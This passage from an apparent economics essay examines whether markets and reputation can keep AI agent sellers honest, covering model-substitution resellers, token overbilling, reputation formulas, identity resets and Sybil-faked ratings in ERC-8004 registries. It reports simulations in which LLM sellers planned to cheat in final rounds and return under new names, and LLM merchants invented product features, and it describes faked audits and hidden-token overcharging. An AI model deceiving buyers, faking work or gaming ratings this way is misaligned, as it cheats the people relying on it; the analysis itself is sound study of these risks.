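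Letting buyers recognise individual sellers had mixed effects. When the sellers' goal was to maximise their own payoff, the four buyers together earned $55 over 16 rounds, less than the $102 they could have had by staying out of the market. They kept returning to cheap sellers who had cheated them. When the sellers had no stated goal, recognition raised the buyers' income from $103 to $184.

A one-line instruction had a much larger effect than any of this. With no rules and no recognition, sellers told to care only about fairness, or about the total payoff of both sides, gave too little treatment in at most about 6% of cases. Their honesty came from the goal in their instructions, and market-driven alignment is meant to work without such a goal. The sellers who cared about total payoff also set their prices so low that they lost money, and no operator would run such an agent for long. By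 contrast, fair sellers earned 85 cents a round under verifiability without recognition, compared with 54 cents for selfish ones. But every market contained only one type of seller, so nobody knows whether the fair sellers would have won customers from the selfish ones.

Erlei's experimental markets provide some evidence that showing buyers an AI's goal can make such markets more efficient. Participants could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, sellers whose AIs gave weight to other people's interests outcompeted sellers whose AIs were selfish, and the markets became very efficient. When the goals were hidden, the improvement disappeared. Buyers could trust the goals they saw because the experimenter guaranteed them, but in an open registry any provider can claim to be devoted to its customers' welfare.

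These are simulations with invented illnesses, and both models are old by late-2026 standards. A newer buying agent may well notice markups, but it would still need to know which treatment it had received.

### Sellers who swap the model

Most evidence from real sales comes from services that resell access to AI models. These are ordinary websites, not agent marketplaces, but their customers have the same problem because they can't see which model wrote the text they receive. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term model substitution for a seller that covertly runs a different model from the one it bills for.

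Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers, and tested 24 offerings from three popular ones in late 2025. They relied mainly on a fingerprinting test, in which they sent fixed questions and compared the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 offerings failed. One reseller charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5, but the replies most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. In trials where the researchers knew which model was in use, the test missed 5% of swaps and wrongly flagged honest sellers 3% of the time, so false alarms can hardly explain eleven failures.

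Passing the test did not guarantee good service either. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, yet they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the right model but cut back its reasoning to save money. If so, the resellers described their product accurately but provided too little service.

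A higher price may not signal a better seller. In this sample, price did not predict how far accuracy fell. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a hint of a link between price and whether answers matched the official ones, among 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Answers differed detectably at seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price, and at two of the ten that didn't. With so few sellers, that gap could be chance, and altered settings could change the answers even if the reseller hadn't swapped the model. A second round of tests 11 to 18 days later covered 35 reseller-model pairs, and seven gained or lost a warning flag, so a clean result may not last a fortnight.

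Neither study chose its sellers at random, so the failure rates can't be generalised to the whole market. But the problem also occurs among better-known sellers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial services and found silent substitutions, lost conversation history and charges that didn't match the advertised prices.

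### Bills that buyers cannot check

Sellers usually charge for AI text by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens and a seller might report as four, charging the buyer double for the same word.

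Competition can make this worse. Suppose an honest seller charges $10 per million tokens, and a dishonest rival charges $5 but reports twice as many tokens as it used. The rival earns the same from each answer but looks half as expensive, so a buying agent that compares price lists will choose the rival.

If sellers disclosed more about how the model chose each token, buyers could challenge implausible splits. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. But a seller doesn't need the longest split to cheat, and with a simple shortcut could overcharge by up to 11.2% for one small model when its settings allowed very varied word choices, and by 0.28% under tighter settings. The researchers propose charging the same price for every character, so that the way the seller splits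 the text no longer affects the bill.

This works only for text the buyer can see. Many models reason at length before they answer, and sellers bill for that reasoning while showing at most a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which a 326-token answer came with 2,624 hidden tokens. Sellers could similarly overcharge when agents make many calls the buyer cannot see, which *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls "call inflation". *CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted third party check the hidden tokens, and *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) puts this method's detection rate at 94.7%. However, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that sellers can fool billing audits that rely on the sellers' own evidence. It recommends attestation by secure hardware, cryptographic proofs or an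 independent re-run instead.

Wu and colleagues also checked the resellers' bills. For identical requests, five of the 20 resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. The researchers could see their account balance at six services, and all six charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported, including the unexplained extra tokens at one of them. Those tokens may be genuine, for instance if the reseller adds its own long instructions to every request, but a buyer cannot tell from the invoice.

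### What a buyer can check, and at what cost

A defender of market-driven alignment can reply that buyers needn't take quality on trust. They can test the work, have someone repeat it or demand proof of how the provider did it. Each method turns some credence goods into goods that a buyer can judge.

#### Testing

Testing works best when checking the work is much easier than doing it. If a buying agent orders a function that sorts a list, it can run the function on a thousand lists for almost nothing. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) ranks the checks available for software work from least to most informative: automated analysis of the code, running tests, and review by experts who try to break the software. The more informative checks also cost more.

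Zhang and colleagues recommend that buyers of access to an AI model send it at least 24 test questions before the first use, then a few more every day or every few thousand requests. A steady customer can afford this, but a buyer that wants a single answer for a tenth of a cent can't. Any buyer also needs access to the genuine model, or a record of its replies, for comparison.

Tests can also give wrong results. With 80 questions, the test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) caught 78% of sellers that had swapped the model completely, but it also wrongly flagged 8% of those that had only slightly changed the randomness of the model's answers. Sellers can also swap the model on only a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes this as the hard case, because it saves money and leaves most answers untouched. If a seller swaps the model on 1% of requests at random, a buyer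 that sends 20 test questions has an 82% chance of receiving answers only from the genuine model.

The software firm could test its auditor by hiding a known flaw in the code. An auditor that never looked would miss it, but one that ran only a quick scan might find an obvious flaw. Planting a subtle one takes the expertise the firm was trying to buy.

#### Repeating the work

A buyer can also give the same job to a second provider and compare the results. This suits calculations that have one right answer. But AI models usually include some randomness, so two honest providers can return different results. The results of two providers who skipped the work would also match if both simply reported "no flaws found".

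Repeating audits is also expensive. An honest audit leaves the firm $4 better off, but paying $10 for a second one turns that gain into a $6 loss. Repeating only one audit in ten costs an average of $1 per audit, which leaves the firm $3 better off. Whether so few checks would deter providers from faking audits depends on how much they lose when a buyer catches them.

#### Proving what ran

Finally, the provider can supply evidence that a particular program ran on a particular input. Secure hardware can sign a statement confirming this, or the provider can compute a cryptographic proof. Either would expose a swapped model. Wu and colleagues point out that these methods need the seller's cooperation, while their own comparisons use only what any customer can see. A reseller of a closed model would need the company that runs the model to take part. Providers also have to pay for the hardware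 or extra computing, and they will pass that cost on.

A proof of this kind provides verifiability in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's sense. The firm would know that it got the full audit program rather than the quick scan, which rules out overcharging. It still wouldn't know whether its code needed the full audit, or whether the program is good at finding flaws.

| Service | Practical check | Cost of checking | What can still go wrong |
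|---|---|---|---|
| Data lookup | Ask a second source | About the price of another lookup | Both sources share an error |
| Code with a clear specification | Run tests | Writing the tests, plus a little computing | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Access to a named model | Test questions, or signed proof | Dozens of questions, repeated regularly, or a seller able to supply proof | Rare swaps escape the questions |
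| Token bill | Compare with the official count, or pay by the character | A duplicate request, or a new pricing scheme | Overcharging for hidden reasoning |
| Security audit | Planted flaw or second audit | Expert time, or another $10 | Flaws that every auditor misses |
| Legal, medical or research advice | Review by a human expert | Often more than the advice itself | Experts disagree |

One part of the audit is easier to check. If a provider reports a specific flaw and explains how to exploit it, the firm can try the attack on a copy of its system. The firm could pay only for confirmed flaws, as many companies already do with human security researchers. If one honest audit in four finds a flaw, the provider needs $32 per flaw to cover the $8 cost of each audit, and a provider that fakes audits earns nothing. But providers will then avoid code that looks clean, because they expect no income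 from it. A firm whose code is probably sound may get no reports, and it won't know whether anyone looked.

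## When a good reputation is worth more than cheating

The second premise of market-driven alignment is that a provider loses more than it gains by giving bad service. Faking the $10 security audit costs the provider $1 instead of $8, a saving of $7. With no court or gatekeeper to punish it, the provider can lose only future business. An agent's reputation is the public record of its past dealings, in so far as that record affects its future business. Reputation keeps the provider honest if faking the audit would cost it more than $7 in later profit.

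### The lowest price that keeps a provider honest

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when a good reputation is worth more to a seller than cheating. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers care only about wealth. But they also assumed that when a seller cheats one customer, all the others know by the next period and never trust that seller again. In such a market, a seller stays honest only if it earns more than its costs on honest sales, because a seller that merely breaks even loses nothing when its customers leave.

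To apply this to the audit, call the price p, the cost of an honest audit cH and the cost of a fake one cL. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar earned next period. If the provider sells one audit per period, honest work earns p − cH each time, and the whole stream is worth (p − cH)/(1 − d). Faking earns p − cL once and nothing afterwards. So honesty pays when

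(p − cH)/(1 − d) ≥ p − cL

or, rearranged,

p ≥ cH + ((1 − d)/d) × (cH − cL).

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) derived the same formula for a competitive market that new firms can enter. With d = 0.9, the lowest price that keeps the auditor honest is 8 + (1/9) × 7, or about $8.78. The actual price is $10. At that price, honest work is worth $20 in total, while a single fake brings in $9.

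A fake audit gains the provider $7, and each later honest audit earns $2. For honesty to be worth at least as much, the provider must expect at least three and a half more audits, counted at today's value. A discount factor d of 0.9 is equivalent to nine more audits. Interest hardly matters over periods of a day or a week, so d mostly reflects the chance that the provider will still be in business and find another customer.

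Competition normally pushes prices down to cost. But at $8, the cost of an honest audit, a provider earns nothing by doing the work and $7 by faking it, so a sensible buyer should refuse that price however good the provider's record is. The second premise therefore sets a minimum price, which limits the price competition that the fourth premise relies on.

Shapiro explains why the extra 78 cents doesn't attract endless newcomers. A newcomer has no record, so buyers pay it only what the worst quality costs to produce, $1 for the audit. At that price a faker breaks even. An honest newcomer loses $7 on its first audit, then earns 78 cents on each later one, and those earnings have a present value of exactly $7. The premium therefore only covers the cost of building a reputation, so nobody makes an excess profit overall.

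This works only if buyers understand that a very low price is a warning. The GPT-5.1 buyers in Erlei and Meub's simulated markets mostly sought low prices instead. Enough buyers like that would push the price below $8.78, and honest providers would then have no reason to stay honest.

### How often buyers have to catch a fake

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers catch every fake. Suppose instead that they catch only some, but still never deal again with a provider they have caught. At a price of $10, the provider's future business is worth $18 (nine audits at $2 each). It loses this only if buyers catch the fake, so they have to catch at least 7/18 of fakes, or about 39%. If they catch fewer, the provider does best by faking every audit until buyers catch it.

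A higher price can make up for poor detection, but only up to a point:

| Share of fakes that buyers catch | Lowest price that keeps the provider honest |
|---|---|
| 100% | $8.78 |
| 50% | $9.56 |
| 39% | $10.00 |
| 20% | $11.89 |
| 10% | $15.78 |

An audit is worth only $14 to the firm, so if buyers catch one fake in ten, no price the firm would pay keeps the provider honest. This is a serious problem for credence goods such as audits, because few buyers ever find out that an audit was fake.

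A delay in discovering fakes has a similar effect. If buyers take n periods to discover a fake, the d in the formula becomes dⁿ. When discovery takes five audits, the lowest price rises from $8.78 to $12.85. According to Shapiro, forgiving customers and infrequent sales also raise the premium.

AI agents can trade much faster than people, which can reduce the lowest honest price if buyers also expose fakes quickly. If a provider sells a hundred audits a day, the next sale is minutes away, and d might be 0.999 per sale. The lowest honest price is then less than a cent above cost, provided that buyers expose a fake before the next sale. If exposure takes a day, the provider can fake a hundred audits first, and the lowest honest price goes back up to about $8.74.

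Buyers can also mistake honest work for cheating. A careful auditor can miss a flaw, and the client may conclude that the auditor never looked. Suppose buyers wrongly condemn 5% of honest audits and never return. An honest provider then has less future business to lose by cheating, and honesty no longer fully protects that business. To deter cheating, buyers now have to catch 61% of fakes instead of 39%.

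Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, looked for a way to protect honest merchants from false accusations in a simulated marketplace of AI merchants. The marketplace rated merchants using only complaints, some of which were mistaken. Honest merchants lost 9% of their sales when it lowered ratings in proportion to complaints, but lost none when it ignored complaints up to a little above the rate that honest merchants normally receive. The method works as long as cheated customers complain clearly more often than satisfied ones, which may not be true of customers who buy fake audits.

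### Coming back under a new name

Klein and Leffler mention only in a footnote that a cheat can't start again in the same trade under another name. In an open registry, however, a cheat can drop an identity with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called an identity reset.

Suppose the provider immediately earns the same $10 per audit under the new name. Faking gains $7 today, and the provider pays for the new name next period, when a dollar counts for 90 cents. To deter faking, the name therefore has to cost at least $7/0.9, or about $7.78. Raising the price of audits doesn't help, because the provider earns the higher price under the new name too.

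Registering a new identity costs far less than that. Even adding a top rating on Ethereum costs a median network fee of only 5.5 cents, as measured by Xiong and colleagues and cited by Zhang and colleagues. So buyers have to make starting over expensive by treating every new name worse than an old one. For the audit, they could pay a newcomer at most $2.22 for its first job, and an honest newcomer would lose $5.78 on it.

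Spreading the discount over several jobs doesn't work. If newcomers got $8 for each of their first five audits, a provider could make $7 by faking the first one, then change its name and do it again.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) showed that this is a general problem. In its model, many players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. If a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. In every period, some players leave and new ones replace them.

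If players can't change their names, they can all cooperate by punishing only those who cheated in the previous round. If they can change names freely, a cheat can avoid punishment by coming back as a newcomer. The group could in theory still deter this by agreeing that everyone will stop cooperating after a single act of cheating, but then one malicious player or one typing mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

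Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and the newcomers accept this because they will be established players themselves next time. A veteran who cheats out of turn has to start again as a newcomer and risk being cheated. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than this one.

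Honest newcomers lose out because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. The loss grows with turnover. If 1% of players leave in each period, the group loses about 0.5% of the points it could have earned, rising to about 5% if 10% leave. The loss would be relatively large in a market where operators constantly launch and retire agents.

People pay such dues in real markets. Friedman and Resnick report that traders of cards for the game *Magic* expected the person without a record to post their card first. But the dues can be too small to deter anyone. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) had an established eBay dealer sell matched batches of vintage postcards under his own highly rated name and under new names. The established name earned 7.6% more. On a $10 audit that is 76 cents. Even if a new name never shook off this discount, it would cost a cheat only $7.60 in total,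 slightly less than the $7.78 needed. (eBay can also suspend sellers, so its buyers had less reason to be harsh.)

An entry fee is more direct, and newcomers who pay it can then expect fair treatment. But a fee that deters a rich cheat may keep out honest players who are poor, or small providers who earn little compared with the fee. Friedman and Resnick prefer names that a person can get only once. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies one name for each market, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature so that it doesn't learn which name it has certified. Players may still use ordinary names, but others won't trust those who do.

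This would also solve much of the problem for AI agents if the certificate went to the operator rather than the software. But someone would have to check operators' real identities, which a permissionless market is designed to avoid. Friedman and Resnick also concede that a cheat could get several names by borrowing other people's identities.

### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

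The provider considered so far cheats on one audit at a time. Gatta and colleagues study a provider that can use its good reputation to commit one large theft. They treat reputation as capital that the provider builds through honest work and can later cash in.

This capital consists of the score and the length of the record behind it. A score of 95 from three customers brings in less business than the same score from three thousand. In the numerical examples, score and record length each range from 0 to 1, and the volume of business is the square root of their product. A provider with a perfect score but a record length of 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum business.

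In each period, the provider can work honestly or steal. Honest work earns a fee on the money it handles, and the provider chooses how much effort to put into quality. If it steals, it takes part of that money and starts again with hardly any reputation. Gatta and colleagues define the temptation as the value of stealing minus the value of honest work.

A better reputation raises both values. It brings in more business, so the provider has more future fees to lose, but clients also trust it with more money that it could steal now. To see which effect is larger, let θ be the share of the entrusted money that the provider can steal, f its fee as a share of that money, and β the discount factor. Each extra dollar of business adds θ to the theft and f/(1 − β) to the value of honest work. Without a deposit, and if reputations change very slowly, temptation therefore rises with reputation when

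θ(1 − β) > f.

Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06 as their baseline. The turning point is then β = 1 − 0.06/0.7, or about 0.914. Suppose an agent makes purchases with its clients' money on these terms:

| Clients' money per period | One theft | All fees from honest work, β = 0.90 | All fees from honest work, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $700 | $600 | $1,200 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |

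At β = 0.90, theft is worth $100 more than honest work for the smaller agent and $1,000 more for the larger one. If starting again costs $500, the agent stays honest while it is small and steals once it handles more than $5,000. Its clients would see a clean record until the theft. At β = 0.95, honest work is worth more than theft at both sizes, and the difference grows with the agent's reputation.

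A large enough cost of starting again could still deter theft even when temptation rises. With the paper's other baseline figures and β = 0.90, the formulas for very slow updating give a threshold of about 45% of the largest possible volume of business. With β = 0.95, theft never pays. The simple rule becomes less reliable when reputations change faster. Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically and found that temptation can then rise over some ranges of reputation and fall over others.

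The turning point is Klein and Leffler's condition applied to each dollar of business. An honest $10 audit earns 20 cents per dollar of price and a fake one earns 90 cents, so the turning point is about 0.78. This is also the lowest discount factor at which honest auditing at $10 is at least as profitable in the long run as faking. Because the auditor's profit margin is fairly high, reputation works better for it than for an agent that handles large sums for a small fee.

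Providers that never steal may still let the quality of their work fall. In a version of the model where every provider stays honest, providers put in less effort as their score rises, because each further improvement brings in less extra business. A longer record makes each improvement in the score more valuable, so providers with longer records put in more effort.

### Keeping part of the old record

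A provider that has cheated can change its name, or keep it and accept a worse score. Gatta and colleagues find that a forced restart generally deters cheating in more situations than a worse score does.

Much of a provider's old reputation survives a single betrayal. Suppose a provider has a score of 0.9, and new behaviour makes up a tenth of the updated score. One complete betrayal lowers the score to 0.81. Its record stays just as long, so the provider loses only about 5% of its business. A forced restart would reduce both its score and its record to 0.01.

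This is compatible with Friedman and Resnick, for whom new names are the problem, because a cheating agent that can either keep its identity or replace it will choose whichever costs it less. It will replace its identity if new names quickly earn as much as old ones, and keep it if a bad rating hardly affects its score. Reputation therefore deters cheating only when the agent would lose a lot of money either way.

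ERC-8004, the registry standard, doesn't specify how to combine ratings into a score, so each marketplace or buyer decides how much a betrayal counts. In a plain average, one betrayal counts for very little. If a provider has a thousand ratings of 95 and then gets a zero, its average falls only to 94.9. A buyer could refuse to deal with any provider that has even one serious complaint, but then a rival could ruin an honest provider with a single false complaint.

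### Changing what is behind the name

A human firm that wants to cut quality may have to replace its staff, which takes time and which customers may notice. An AI agent's operator can replace the underlying model in a few minutes and keep the same name, wallet and ratings. This gives the auditor's operator a cheap way to profit from a good record, by building it with a capable model and then switching to one that writes confident reports for $1.

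Some model swaps are innocent, since operators update their software constantly and a newer model may be better. After an update, the operator's record still gives it something to lose, but buyers may no longer be able to judge the software by that record. For example, a thousand good audits by the old model are weak evidence of how well its replacement will perform.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, model or software version, wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. Buyers could then give less weight to ratings earned by an older version. If they gave those ratings too little weight, operators would have a reason to avoid useful updates. Someone would also need to verify that the agent is running the version its operator names.

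*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) also lists model updates among the things that make an agent's identity less persistent, along with replacement names that are easy to get and scores that an agent can't take from one market to another. How much a bad record hurts a seller therefore depends partly on how people design the market's software.

#### Selling the name

An operator can also sell its agent's ERC-8004 identity, along with its history, and the buyer may be worse than the seller. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market where customers can't see names change hands, and found no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. The audit example shows how a dishonest operator can outbid an honest one. At $10 an audit, an established name is worth $20 to an honest operator, but about $47 to one that fakes every audit if buyers catch only one fake in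 ten. If buyers caught every fake, the name would be worth only $9 to the faker.

Being able to sell a name could also encourage honesty. In Tadelis's *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2001), owners are in business only briefly, but they can sell their name when they leave, so they have a reason to keep its record clean until then. Filipovich (2000) tested this idea in several model economies and found that trade in names didn't improve outcomes and could make them worse.

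Blockchains make some of these sales visible, because anyone can see a token move to another wallet. Seeing a sale may not deter customers. In *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012), customers keep trusting a reputable name even after they have watched it change hands. An operator can also sell without leaving a trace on the ledger by handing over the secret key to its wallet, but the buyer then has to trust that the seller kept no copy.

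#### Leaving without notice

The condition for honesty depends on future sales, and the operator usually knows before anyone else when these will end. The operator may be about to retire the agent because a better model has come out, or because it needs the computing power for something else. If fewer than four audits remain, doing them all honestly earns less than the $7 from faking one, while customers still see the same good record.

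This happens with human sellers too. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, cite research finding that eBay sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left. They simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers, and ratings were the only restraint on cheating. Sellers earned $4 from an honestly described high-quality product and $6 from a low-quality product sold as high quality.

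Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. In all five runs, every seller planned to exploit the final rounds. About 63% planned to return under a new identity, and 43% planned to exploit the opening rounds, before the first ratings appeared. The sellers cheated much less than these answers suggest, with counterfeits making up about 46 of an average 357 sales. Reputation probably deterred them for much of the game, though GPT-4o is an old model, and its stated intentions may not reliably predict its behaviour.

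#### Agents that don't think about future income

Every calculation above assumes that whoever chooses between honest work and cheating cares about future profit. That is a reasonable assumption about an operator. But if the operator leaves the choice to its agent, the prospect of lost sales matters only if the agent takes it into account.

Yang and colleagues tested this with four models that wrote product listings for items from real catalogues. Even when the models were told to be honest, competition led them to invent product features at rates of 63% to 80%. Lower ratings and lost sales alone barely changed their behaviour.

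The researchers then gave each merchant a short note whenever its rating fell, with instructions to watch its rating and sales and reconsider anything that might have lowered them. The note didn't mention honesty. When merchants kept it in memory, their rate of inventing features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two that did it most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without the note in memory, merchants went back to inventing features as soon as their ratings recovered. Explaining in every round that invented features would reduce their sales worked much less well, and the rate stayed near 50%.

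Any operator could easily add such a note. None of the four models is recent, and a newer one may make the connection without it. But a model better at weighing future income will also be better at detecting when buyers catch fewer than 39% of fakes.

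## Fake identities and ratings in open registries

Reputation can deter a provider from faking the $10 security audit only if its ratings come from real customers. In a permissionless market, the provider's operator can write the ratings itself by opening fifty wallets, posing as a satisfied client with each one and giving its own provider fifty scores of 95. This creates a good record, which the provider couldn't get just by resetting its identity to escape a bad one.

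In a Sybil attack, one party secretly controls many identities to gain the influence of many separate participants. Computer scientists call these Sybil identities, after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities.

### Why an open network can't count its members

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer can tell whether two unfamiliar identities on a network belong to different parties. Without a trusted authority, the only direct test is to set a task that one party couldn't do alone. For example, the computer could send every newcomer a hard puzzle and admit only those who solve it in time.

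Douceur showed that testing identities with computational puzzles fails in several ways. An attacker with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as fifty members. If members don't all receive their puzzles at the same time, the attacker can solve them one after another and create as many identities as it likes. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help either. If three members' word is enough, an attacker that gets three identities admitted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

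He concluded that a large open system can't realistically prevent the attack without some central authority. Some systems rely on one implicitly. For instance, a network that identifies its members by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate those addresses.

The ERC-8004 registries don't set newcomers any test. Anyone who can pay the network fee can open another wallet and post another rating.

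### Why a single score for everyone can't resist the attack

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of formulas cannot discount fake ratings. They treated a reputation system as a network, in which participants are points and their dealings or ratings are links. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on who the participants are. A plain average is symmetric, and so is a formula that gives more weight to highly rated raters. No symmetric score can resist Sybil attacks unless it ranks everyone equally.

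Suppose an attacker creates a fake counterpart of every participant in the market and a copy of every rating. The best auditor's counterpart then has the same pattern of links around it as the real auditor. A formula that uses only this pattern must give both the same score.

Even this extreme attack would have been affordable. Base had 122,798 ratings by mid-May 2026, and posting one cost a median of $0.0027, according to Xiong and colleagues. Copying all of them would have cost about $330, plus the fees to register the copied agents.

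The solution is to make an agent's score depend on which buyer is asking. A buyer can start from the agents it already trusts, then move to the agents those trust, and so on. It never reaches the copied network, because no real participant has a link to it. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which scores based on such paths resist the attack. However, an agent no longer has a single reputation, and a buyer with no connections learns nothing from the scores.

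### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating made from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain (BSC), a blockchain associated with the exchange Binance. They found 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
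| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

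Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% don't link to any description. On BSC most do, but most of those descriptions are the same sentence, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", which 49,187 agents share across the three blockchains. Some bulk registration is innocent. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

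Agents without a description still get ratings. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a description file, so customers probably could not have found or hired them through the registry.

#### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

The registries met none of the four conditions that Xiong and colleagues set for trusting an agent's average score. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few dishonest raters must not be able to move the average at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction with the agent, and manipulation must cost more than it earns.

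Raters choose their own labels and scales. Some score from 0 to 5, others score from 0 to 100, some enter 1 for yes and 0 for no, and some record an agent's revenue in dollars. Even a single label can mix scales. On Ethereum, the middle half of the scores labelled "review" ran from 4 to 86. An agent rated 4 out of 5 by one customer and 86 out of 100 by another would average 45, even though both ratings were high.

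The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the contract accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that down to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still add several top ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of 100s it needs to reach a threshold t is

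n × (t − m)/(100 − t), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one such rating, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

Hardly any ratings came with evidence of a payment or a completed task. Reviewers could have paid without attaching proof, so the researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The others may have paid another way, used a second wallet or tried a free service, but this is unlikely to explain nearly all of them.

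Manipulation is also cheap compared with what agents earn. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of pushing a score past 90. The $7 the auditor gains from one fake audit would buy about 127 ratings on Ethereum or 2,600 on Base.

### How the study found coordinated reviewers

A new wallet is empty, so its owner needs some cryptocurrency to pay the network fee for a rating. The blockchain shows where the first deposit came from. Xiong and colleagues traced these deposits back on all three blockchains and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. For example, if wallet A first funded B and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group.

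This method can flag innocent people. It ignores funding from smart contracts but counts funding from ordinary wallets, and exchanges often pay out withdrawals from a few ordinary wallets. Two strangers who bought their first coins on the same exchange could therefore look coordinated, as could customers of a company that sets up wallets for them. The researchers call the groups it flags "candidate" campaigns. The method also misses attackers who fund each wallet from a different source.

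The behaviour of some groups is much stronger evidence. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings there. Nearly three quarters of those 21,863 ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The wallets clearly did not belong to independent customers, but the main method would have missed them because the money came through a contract.

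The exact shares of flagged reviewers are uncertain, but most ratings on BSC and Base probably don't come from independent customers. Flagged ratings are less common on Ethereum, but they are concentrated on the agents a buyer would be most likely to hire. Among Ethereum agents with a valid file, a declared service and ratings from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 15.9 points.

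Some coordinated ratings are unfavourable. On BSC, the median agent with both flagged and unflagged ratings scored 9.1 points higher after the flagged ones were removed. Some of these reviewers may be attacking rivals, and others may be running automated tests or trying out software.

The study didn't measure whether any buyer lost money or how often buying agents consult these scores. Median receipts were 70 cents, so any losses may have been small so far.

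### The designers' reply

ERC-8004 warns that unfiltered scores are open to Sybil attacks, so buyers are not meant to trust the raw average. Its summary function runs only if the caller lists the reviewers to include. Separate services are expected to compute scores and rate the reviewers.

This is a fair defence of the standard. A buyer that supplies its own list of reviewers no longer treats all identities alike, so Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result doesn't apply. But a firm ordering its first audit doesn't know any reviewers, and even if a buyer does have reviewers it trusts, they may never have rated the providers it is considering.

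A buyer could instead use a scoring service such as Helixa, which already computes its own score for agents on Base. But Xiong and colleagues say that the expected system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet, and that scoring services still have to work with ratings that are easy to fake. If most buyers came to rely on one service, it would also decide in practice who gets hired, much as a gatekeeper does.

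### The Lemon Market experiment

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, tested whether AI buyers could protect themselves from fraud. In their Lemon Market experiment, twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest operator secretly controls none, three, six or nine of the seller identities, depending on the run. It sells only cars in poor condition, advertises them as better, and writes each identity's listings in a different style.

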